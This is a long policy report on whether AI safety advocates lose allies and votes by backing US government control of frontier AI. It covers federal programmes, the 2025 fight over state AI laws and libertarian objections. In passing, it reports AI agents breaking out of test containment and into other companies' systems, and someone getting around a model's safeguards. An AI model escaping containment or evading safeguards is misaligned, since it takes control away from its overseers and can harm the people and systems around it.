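# Coalition and Partisan Costs of AI Safety Advocates Backing State Control of AI

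## What counts as state control of AI, and what the federal government already does

AI safety advocates are people and groups who campaign for measures against catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Some think that ordinary regulation will not be enough, and that the US government should own the leading AI companies, direct them, or build the most capable systems itself. A group deciding whether to say so publicly has to consider which allies, lawmakers and voters it would lose or gain. This is a separate question from whether state control would make AI safer.

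People use the same terms for very different AI policies. A senator who hears "government AI project" may picture a grant to a national laboratory, while a lobbyist pictures a federal takeover of OpenAI. In this report, a frontier AI company is a developer of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. State control is government power to decide what such a company builds or releases, whether through ownership, compulsion or a government-run project. Plenty of government activity around AI involves money, advice or inspection but isn't state control, because the companies still make those decisions.

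### The forms, from weakest to strongest

Government involvement comes in roughly six forms, which differ in how far they move decisions from the company to the state. (Testing and licensing usually count as one form, but they put the last word in different hands.)

| Form | Who decides what to build | Who decides what to release |
|---|---|---|
| Research programme | The company, for its own models; the agency, for the science it funds | The company |
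| Testing | The company | The company, after officials have had a look |
| Licensing | The company, within the licence's conditions | The company, if officials give permission |
| Equity stake | The board and managers | The board and managers, unless the state's shares carry a veto or a majority |
| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | The government, as far as its order reaches | The government, as far as its order reaches |
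| Federal AGI project | The government, for the project's own systems | The government, for the project's own systems |
| Hard nationalization | The government | The government |

A government research programme has little effect on AI companies. Officials choose scientific problems, fund the work and perhaps train some specialised models, and companies such as OpenAI can decide whether to take part.

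Under a testing regime, officials examine a model but the company decides whether to release it, while under a licensing regime the company needs their permission. Licensing gives officials power over release, but not the power to order a company to build a different model. The United States has testing without licensing. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models before public release, with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leading the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar arrangements. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) summarised it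 as an order on cyber defence and coordination with industry. The order matters for state control because it includes a voluntary 30-day pathway for giving federal evaluators access to a model before release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that Trump declined to make that access a condition of release.

An equity stake, meaning government ownership of part of a company's shares, covers the widest range of control of any item on the list. A 10% stake brings some votes and perhaps some information, but managers still run the company. A single "golden share," which carries a veto over major decisions, can matter more than a large ordinary holding. A majority holding, such as the federal government had in General Motors in 2009, brings effective control. The Trump administration already owns part of the chipmaker Intel, and Trump and Senator Bernie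 Sanders have each floated public stakes in AI companies. Judging such a proposal requires knowing how many shares the government would get and what votes they carry.

The obvious tool for compelling AI companies is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to make developers of powerful models report their safety-test results and their large computing clusters. A stronger order might make a company serve government contracts ahead of its other customers, which is an ordinary use of the law. An even stronger order might make a company withhold or retrain a model, but that would be new and would very likely end in court.

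A federal AGI project is a government-run or government-directed effort to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most work. Hard nationalization means that the government takes ownership of a company or its key assets, such as its trained models and data centres. People often confuse the two, but a government could do one without the other. It could build its own system while OpenAI and Anthropic kept competing with it, or it could forcibly absorb them into its project. If an advocate calls for a "national AI project" without saying which of these they mean, listeners will usually assume the version they like least.

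### The argument that control would arrive in small pieces

In 2024, much of the discussion of state control among people worried about AI was about a new Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that Washington would pull frontier AI research into a single government project once officials understood the security stakes. The AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke agreed that security concerns would put pressure on Washington, but they didn't think the result would be a single government project.

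Cheng and Katzke argue that as models become more useful for cyberwarfare and weapons, US officials will want more control over them, because the government has treated military and technological superiority as a priority for decades. But they expect officials to avoid a full takeover, for fear that removing competition and private incentives would lose the country its lead. The parent companies are also enormous (Nvidia alone was worth about $3 trillion at the time), and a company like Google has integrated its AI laboratory into the rest of its business, so separating it would bring years of legal and political resistance. Since the government can get most of what it wants through less drastic measures, they expect it to adopt those a few at a time, as events seem to demand, and turn to ownership only as a last resort. They call this soft nationalization.

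Cheng and Katzke sorted the tools into thirteen preliminary sets, each ordered from light to heavy. Oversight, for instance, starts with reporting and goes up to permanent government liaisons inside the company, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Management starts with advisers and goes up to board seats and government-approved executives, as at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. Other sets cover security clearances for researchers, classification of research, caps on computing power and government shareholding. Cheng and Katzke were forecasting and said explicitly that they recommended none of these measures.

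An early objection was to the term "soft nationalization." Most American industries live with inspectors, reporting rules and licences, and nobody says the government has softly nationalized them. Cheng and Katzke's side conceded that the label fits the monitoring and oversight tools badly. The wording is a minor issue for a forecaster, but it is more serious for a campaigner who needs the votes of people who like inspections, hate nationalization, and may balk at hearing inspections called a kind of nationalization.

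A Cairo Review article published after the June 2026 order judged that soft nationalization was already under way and that formal nationalization was not close. It expects visibility to come first, through evaluations and incident reports, followed by conditional permission for some training runs and releases, and then integration with defence and intelligence work. It expects hard nationalization to become a serious option only if those stages disappoint the government or a crisis intervenes. The article also cites a draft bill in which Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and treats it as an early sign of contingency planning.

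The best evidence for the forecast comes from the summer of 2026, when the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's powerful Mythos 5 model. Officials believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards, and Amazon's cloud business had reportedly raised the alarm. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. According to The Cairo Review, nobody could say who had the authority to decide, and cloud providers, companies, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised. The government exercised power over the model's release while Anthropic remained entirely private. In the same year, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over military uses of the company's models.

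But federal control has not increased steadily. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report to the government. Trump revoked it when he returned to office, and his own 2026 order only asks for cooperation. Legal requirements have loosened, but several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access to their models anyway. Cheng and Katzke seem right that control would come through small levers before any change of ownership. They said less about informal pressure like this, which gives advocates no statute to support or oppose.

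### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the federal programme that people most easily mistake for a state AI project. Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". His officials repeated that comparison and also compared the mission to the Apollo programme.

Trump gave the Department of Energy much more specific instructions on what to build. According to Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*, the planned American Science and Security Platform would connect the national laboratories' supercomputers to secure cloud computing, give researchers protected access to scientific datasets, supply AI models for particular scientific fields, and add partly autonomous tools for experiments and manufacturing. The fields include biotechnology, critical materials,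 nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. Hendrix also notes that much of this resembles FASST, an initiative Biden's Energy Department launched in 2024.

The order's deadlines are for taking inventory. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reports that the department had 90 days to identify available computing resources, 120 days to choose initial datasets and plan how to include them, and 240 days to review its capacity for AI-directed experiments. It also had to name at least 20 scientific challenges for the mission. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, using 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff.

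The order came with no money. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) explain in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that an executive order cannot create funding or legal authority, so the full vision depended on Congress, other agencies and private partners. They found one existing appropriation that seemed to match, $150 million through September 2026 for "transformational artificial intelligence models". The law behind it mentions "self-improving" models, which sounds like what safety advocates worry about, but the accompanying applications are chip design and energy technology, and $150 million is a small sum by the standards of frontier AI.

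On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced that federal agencies had committed a larger sum, more than $5 billion (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The agencies chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. That averages around $18 million a project, enough to pay for a serious piece of laboratory science but not to train a frontier model. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* page now describes Genesis as a flagship science initiative that unites 15 agencies.

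Genesis is a science programme. It gives the Energy Department no say over what frontier AI companies train or when they release it, and it transfers no shares. The companies take part as partners. Long (2025), in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*, reports that 24 of them, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, met officials in December 2025 to coordinate. The classification would change if Congress funded the department to train a general-purpose model at the scale of the leading companies, or if the government made access to federal computers and data depend on companies handing over decisions about release. The 2025 order does not include either change.

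Groups that defend state AI safety laws can also praise Genesis while opposing Trump's attack on those laws, because he put the two in separate orders. A draft order that leaked on 19 November 2025 would have withheld certain federal broadband funds from states whose AI laws the Commerce Department considered "onerous". This would have pushed towards preemption, in which federal rules override state laws on the same subject. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025) reports that the order Trump signed five days later contained none of that language. He dealt with state laws that December in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If he had combined the two, these groups could hardly have praised the science without seeming to endorse the attack on the states.

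The loudest praise for Genesis came from the people who run it. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright promised "a new golden era of American discovery", and the head of the nuclear security agency and the chair of the laboratory directors' council were just as enthusiastic. Their praise is weak evidence of how anyone else feels. Sokhansanj and Arnold's reaction is more useful because they write from outside government. They welcomed the mission as a chance for the government to build the expertise it needs to understand and govern AI in science, but they were concerned that the order left open who could use the platform and how officials would vet them. They were also concerned that automated laboratories and large biological datasets could make it easier to enhance dangerous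 pathogens, and that the administration had not finished revising its biosafety rules.

An advocate can react the same way and lose little support, because nobody loses a company or the right to release a product. Libertarians may object to the spending, but their objection to federal funding of physics laboratories is old and mild. Open-source advocates have some reason to be pleased, since the mission's director, Darío Gil, co-wrote an article in *Science* the day after the launch that urged institutions to foster open-source models. Democrats can recognise Biden's initiative in the mission, and Republicans can claim it as Trump's. Backing government ownership of OpenAI lacks these advantages. It would take something valuable from identifiable people, who would spend money to stop it, and it would require each party to trust whoever holds the White House next.

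Praising Genesis carries little political risk because it commits a group to very little. The praise doesn't bring Washington any closer to controlling frontier AI, and Genesis is meant to speed up research. It would probably be more useful for advocates to attach a request, such as finishing the biosafety rules, and to leave the Manhattan Project comparison to the administration. An advocate who repeats that comparison will sound as though she is asking for a project that puts frontier AI under state control.

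### "Super intelligence" in name

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites and policy documents. The order does not change the government's control over AI. The Next Web's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) explains that it leaves the legal definition unchanged and exempts old rules, contracts and grants. Kratsios had 60 days, until late November, to propose a definition to Congress.

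Safety advocates have long used "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability, but the federal government now uses almost the same word for a spam filter. A group that calls for "public control of superintelligence" may mean control of one hypothetical system, but a congressional aide could reasonably hear a demand to take over the whole industry.

The same day Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of checks, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) sets out:

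- internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

The list is fairly respectable, and safety advocates would recognise most of it. In *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) made the accord the lead item in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, and described it as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Microsoft and Amazon came to the meeting but declined to sign. The signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to write the measures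 into law, and advocates can cite that agreement to the six companies and the president without mentioning state ownership. Free-market groups can accept this type of arrangement too. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) responded favourably to a voluntary framework that October, though it raised questions about what the framework left unanswered.

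The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has no statutory authority and no budget, according to The Next Web's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), though it sounds like the most forceful of the three. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Clayton promised a report within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027, on risks, opportunities and the disclosure of security breaches, with recommendations for using powers that agencies already hold.

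The Force still matters to advocates for two reasons. First, its charter, quoted in part in SiliconANGLE's *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026), requires members to plan for AI-enabled threats while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition". Regulatory capture means that rules or agencies come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain, so a group that proposes a close partnership between the state and two or three AI companies can expect officials to raise the charge. Second, the Force has no powers of its own, but its members do. The Next Web noted that Ferguson's commission was already investigating two of the accord's signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with METR, a non-profit research group, because AI agents had broken out of the environments meant to contain them during tests.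 Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reported that by mid-October the Force was telling companies to report such incidents and warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The Force's requests carry some weight because Ferguson can send legal demands through his commission.

### Three questions to ask of any proposal

Names are a poor guide to how much control the state has. One "Manhattan Project" was a grant programme and one "Force" was a committee, while the one clear exercise of power over a model's release had no official name. It is more useful to ask who owns the company, its models and its computers; who can give binding orders about training or release; and who may refuse, and what happens to them if they do.

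The third question is usually the quickest way to tell the cases apart. Microsoft and Amazon could refuse the accord, which contains no penalty for refusing. A company that skips Genesis loses only the chance of a partnership. A company that receives a binding order under the Defense Production Act can refuse only by going to court, even though its shareholders still own every share. The answer was unclear for Fable 5, which is a reason to count that case as closer to state control than the word "voluntary" suggests. A government that held a tenth of Anthropic's ordinary shares would be a part owner with very little power to direct the company.

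A call for a federal AGI project doesn't answer the third question unless it specifies whether existing companies could stay out and keep building. Libertarians, defence hawks and the companies themselves will all ask about this early, so a group should have its answer ready before it publishes anything.

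## Which allies AI safety advocates have, and what the alliance has achieved

AI safety advocates have no common position on state control, and the best-known groups do not campaign for it. Open support comes mostly from individuals. Aschenbrenner thought a single government project was both likely and necessary. A few writers on the left of the movement want a publicly owned laboratory to do all frontier development. They argue that the White House can already pressure the companies as it pleases, so public institutions with rules would at least be an improvement. The people who may soon fund much of the movement's politics are also divided. Many work at frontier AI companies and will become rich when those companies sell shares to the public. The policy writer Anton Leicht reports in his July 2026 essay *The Flood* that some of these donors favour nationalization, while others want the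 government to treat the companies as responsible stewards of the technology. He doesn't say how many hold each view.

Other advocates have argued against state control, or against some version of it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned in 2025, with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke rivals to sabotage it. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who calls himself "an AI safety guy", objects more narrowly to officials making up their powers case by case. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), written after the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict Fable 5, he expects security agencies to keep handling AI that way unless Congress passes a law. He would give the federal government more authority over AI companies than it has now, subject to due process.

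Most advocacy groups have taken no position on who should own AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, spent much of 2026 arguing about audits, whistleblowers and state laws. So did the Alliance for Secure AI, led by the campaign strategist Brendan Steinhauser. ARI came closest to addressing ownership in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its response to a bill in July. Carson questioned whether a company should be the one to decide to release a model that poses a serious threat, and he credited the bill for letting the government halt deployment. Both positions fall well short of supporting government ownership. A group that endorsed nationalization would be speaking only for itself, though its allies might not recognize that.

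### The fight over state AI laws in 2025

The alliance that such a group could lose formed over a different question, whether US states may regulate AI at all. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main budget bill. Bullock describes it as overriding all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replacing them with essentially nothing. According to Nicky Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, opposition picked up only after the House had passed the bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she would have voted no if she had known the provision was there.

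The bill then went to the Senate under reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by simple majority. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so they could pass it without Democratic votes. But four Republicans voting with the Democrats could remove any part of it.

The moratorium drew largely predictable opposition from the left, including Senators Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders and union leaders. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* also lists consumer advocates and state attorneys general as opponents.

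The opposition on the right was more surprising, and it mattered more because Republicans had the votes. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote an open letter asking the Senate to remove the provision. The Texas legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI and would not meet again for two years. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, sent congressional leaders a letter that 16 other governors signed. The governors backed the budget bill and Trump's ambitions for American AI, but would not accept losing the power to protect their citizens. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was among the first to call for removing the provision, and Senators Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also opposed it.

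Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's strongest backer, tried to save it by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Their compromise would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some kinds of law. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist who hosts the *War Room* podcast, and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1.

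That margin makes the victory look bigger than it was. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, told Woolf that everyone had realised the provision didn't have the votes, and by then senators had little reason to keep supporting it. The real contest was over a handful of Republicans. It is also hard to say how much the safety groups contributed. Much of Woolf's account of the lobbying comes from their own staff, and the pressure that most visibly moved Republicans came from governors and Bannon's side of the party.

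Free-market groups were on the other side. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, Americans for Prosperity argued that a patchwork of state laws would crush startups, and Americans for Tax Reform praised the committee's work on preemption. In January 2026, a free-market coalition asked for temporary federal preemption in Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter*. Safety advocates who worry about losing libertarian organisations already lacked the support of these two in their biggest fight, although they did have Rand Paul's vote.

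### What the allies brought

The safety groups would have struggled to do any of this alone. In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Their allies have much larger followings. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counts more than 500,000 members and supporters and submits testimony to Congress. Unions can reach people through their jobs.

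Parents have a credibility that policy papers lack. In September 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine testified to Congress about their 16-year-old son Adam, who took his own life after conversations with a chatbot. Religious leaders can talk to conservatives who wouldn't read a technical report on AI risk, but these leaders' goals vary. A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 said they wanted AI to accelerate responsibly, not slow down.

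The alliance's main achievement has been to keep the states free to legislate. Supporters of preemption tried again in the annual defence bill later in 2025, and the White House proposed a framework that would do much the same, as Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in attacking it. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, all of which a ten-year moratorium would have blocked. Bullock points out that the first serious federal bill on the subject took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's law. By stopping the moratorium in 2025, the allies helped preserve that text for a better federal bill.

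### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 many of the same people signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of what they support. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, convened the effort, and its copy of the text is datelined New Orleans, 26 to 28 January. The names at the top are Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research; Bannon; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. Another 904 people and 313 organisations have signed.

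The declaration contains 33 short principles under five headings. The most demanding would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories also want off-switches on powerful systems and a ban on designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human help or resist shutdown. Other principles would require tests of chatbots for harm to mental health, give people rights over their data, deny AI systems legal personhood, and make executives criminally liable when their systems cause catastrophic harm.

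The list is long enough to include something for everybody, which partly explains the signatures. Some of the support is also more qualified than it appears. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, said it supports "the spirit" of the principles and added eight demands of its own, including ones on collective bargaining, copyright and a voice for workers in AI research.

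*Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that 80% of 1,004 likely voters preferred human control with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI, while 10% preferred the faster course. The institute commissioned the poll to promote the declaration and asked people to choose between pairs of opposing statements. The result is decent evidence that voters like the general idea, but it can't show how they would feel about a particular bill or a government takeover.

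None of the principles mentions nationalization. A supporter of state control could cite the one on independent oversight, which would give reviewers authority to prohibit or override highly autonomous systems. An opponent could cite more of them. The signatories say that decisions about AI's role in society need democratic support and should not be made by "unilateral corporate or government decree". They reject monopolies that concentrate power. They also reject government bailouts of AI companies, and some people would see a large equity stake as a bailout.

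Backing a federal AGI project would be especially awkward for a group that has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, because the group would have to explain why the prohibition should apply to OpenAI but not to the Department of Energy.

### Stopping a law and passing one

Hawley and Markey could both vote to remove the moratorium in 2025 without agreeing on anything else. They were part of a blocking coalition, an alliance whose members agree on what to stop but not necessarily on what to pass. A winning coalition has to be large enough to pass a law, which in the Senate usually means 60 votes, and its members have to accept the same text, including the parts they dislike. Removing the moratorium took the Democrats and four Republicans. An ordinary AI bill in that Senate would have needed thirteen Republicans even if every Democrat supported it, and a president willing to sign it.

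The first good test of whether the allies could help to pass something came on 4 June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, with two more members from each party behind it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) sets out what it offered on safety. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to:

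- publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage
- hire a licensed outside body to check twice a year that they are following the safety rules
- pay up to $1 million a day for violations

The draft would also require developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours. It would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and authorise $100 million a year for it. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had introduced.

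In exchange, states would lose the power to pass or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general keeping a role in enforcement. Bullock believed that courts would read the clause much more broadly. Judges have usually looked at a state law's effect rather than its stated purpose, so a chatbot rule that a company can meet only by changing how it trains its models might count as regulating development. He thought the clause would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law against AI systems built to produce child sexual abuse material, and might override several states' laws on chatbots and children. It would also block whatever the states would otherwise have passed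 from 2027 through 2029. He therefore judged the draft, as written, worse than no law.

ARI started running adverts against preemption in Massachusetts a few days before the draft came out. Carson called the preemption clause a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor on state protections into a ceiling. He argued that states had protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Steinhauser praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it over the same clause.

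Some of Trahan's local allies soon objected too. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible wrote to her on 17 June, urging her to reconsider. Industry also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), and the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies from the start.

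### Does a broad alliance tie advocates' hands?

Leicht thinks the episode exposed a weakness in the safety groups' whole strategy, which he sees as two bets. The first is that they will get better offers as public concern about AI grows, so they defeat early deals. The second is their commitment to the "almost impossibly broad" alliance that beat the moratorium. In his view, the alliance is very good at blocking proposals, but most of its members are child-safety groups, unions and populists, who would never give up state laws in return for rules on catastrophic risk. The safety groups therefore can't easily make that trade, even when they might want to.

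Leicht was particularly unhappy with ARI's adverts. He writes that they left out what the draft would do for safety, and that one closed on a candlelight vigil for dead children. He admits that he liked the draft and that it was probably never going to pass. But he worries that the next legislator who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with the alliance about copyright or privacy may decide to leave AI alone after watching what happened to Trahan. He proposes more separate safety groups, each able to talk to a different part of American politics.

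Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, had already answered an earlier version of this argument in Transformer's article. He said that Congress will do something about AI either way, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the result. He thinks safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they join constituencies that have power of their own. A 2025 poll by Seismic gives him some support. Extinction risk came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group, so a campaign about extinction risk alone would start with very few voters.

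The campaigners also deny that they only want to block. A policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI argued in Fortune (2026) for a federal framework that would give AI developers clear legal duties. When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act in July, Carson said they had fixed some of the problems. He still objected that preemption would start at once, while the new market for outside audits would take years to set up, and that preemption no longer had an end date. Safety advocates were equally critical of a draft bill circulated in October by Anthropic, a supposed ally in the industry. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

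Leicht and Bullock disagree about whether the allies would accept preemption in exchange for safety rules. Leicht says they never would. Bullock thinks most safety advocates would support or stay neutral on a draft that clearly replaced only the states' catastrophic-risk laws with equivalent federal ones, and that child-safety advocates would probably do the same. If he is right, the alliance would accept some preemption and can help to pass a law. The July bill was a partial test because it was meant to preempt less, but ARI feared that sloppy drafting would let courts apply it more widely. Nobody has yet offered the allies the exchange that Bullock describes.

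The decision to wait looks better than it did in the summer. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By 4 December, Congress had three serious frontier bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and none of them would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Six months earlier, getting a Republican partner had meant accepting preemption. The campaigners can't take all the credit, because in the meantime AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and Democrats had won both houses of Congress.

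The waiting also had a downside. Obernolte has not signed on to the revised bill, and only one of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. That act would let officials block a model's release and limit how fast its capabilities grow, which would give them real power over what companies build. A safety group can support it without saying anything about ownership or asking its allies to.

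### What each ally might object to

Federal control of AI would strain this alliance more than the Trahan-Obernolte draft did. The allies came together to defend state AI laws against federal preemption. States generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations, so a federal AGI project could be exempt from those laws even if Congress never mentioned preemption.

Few of these allies have taken a public position on who should own AI companies. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from what each has defended so far, and some individuals will take positions that differ from it.

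| Ally | What it supplies | Form of state control it would probably object to first |
|---|---|---|
| Populist Republicans, such as Hawley and Bannon | Senate votes, and an audience that can put pressure on wavering senators | An equity stake that looks like a bailout |
| Small-government Republicans, such as Paul | A few Senate votes | Compulsion under the Defense Production Act |
| Republican governors and state legislators | State laws, and cover for senators who defy Trump | A federal AGI project beyond the reach of state law |
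| Progressives in Congress, such as Markey and Sanders | Votes and a national following | A federal AGI project run by Trump's White House with the companies as partners |
| Unions | Members, organisers and credibility on jobs | A federal AGI project that gives workers no say |
| Child-safety groups and parents | Testimony and public sympathy | Hard nationalization, if it shields chatbots from state law and lawsuits |
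| Civil-rights and consumer groups | Legal work, testimony and local chapters | A federal AGI project run by security agencies |
| Religious leaders | Moral credibility with conservatives | A federal AGI project that aims at superintelligence |
| AI scientists, such as Bengio | Technical credibility | A federal AGI project that speeds up a race |
| Donors who work at AI companies | Money | Hard nationalization, which threatens their shares, although some of them favour it |

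## How libertarians and free-market conservatives would respond

Libertarians and free-market conservatives have already answered the case for state control in some detail, because Bernie Sanders and Trump both raised it in June 2026. Sanders proposed that the government take half the stock of the largest AI companies, and Trump talked about a partnership that would give the public "pieces" of them. Adam Thierer replied on 8 June for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Two days later, the libertarian Cato Institute published *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven 2026). Clyde Wayne Crews wrote *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against federal regulation in general.

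Libertarians and free-market conservatives reject government ownership, whoever proposes it. Thierer even counts equity stakes and profit-sharing deals as "soft" nationalization, so an advocate who offers a modest public stake as the moderate option will not seem moderate to him.

### Political choice in place of competition

Thierer thinks that markets find good products by letting many firms try things, and that nobody can predict which will succeed. If the government part-owned the industry, officials would have to decide which companies deserve support, which technical approaches to pursue and which uses are acceptable. Companies would then put their effort into pleasing officials.

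He relies mainly on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to confuse the public interest with the interests of the companies already in it. President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers, and he worked with other Democrats to do so.

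Huddleston and DeHaven add that officials would be choosing at a bad time. They compare AI in 2026 to the internet in 1996, and recall that headline writers declared Yahoo the winner in search and asked whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly.

This argument works well against a government that wants to back a national champion, but less well against people who want state control for safety. They probably think competition is part of the danger because it pushes each company to release its models before its rivals do. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left in the hands of oligarchs. Someone who accepts that description wouldn't want thousands of entrepreneurs experimenting with AI. When Congress deregulated the airlines, it abolished the board that set fares but left the Federal Aviation Administration in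 charge of safety, so a supporter of strict safety rules can agree with everything Kahn said about fares.

She would find it harder to defend a federal AGI project with that reply. If the project became the country's only developer, the officials responsible for its success would have a strong incentive to protect it, as Kahn warned.

### An owner that is also the regulator

Huddleston and DeHaven want the government to regulate companies but not own them. A regulator might be lenient with a company because enforcement would lower the value of the government's shares. A procurement office might favour the company the government partly owns. A president might pressure managers for political reasons and describe this as protecting the public's investment. Kimball (2026) similarly argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have an incentive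 to make sure the companies never fail.

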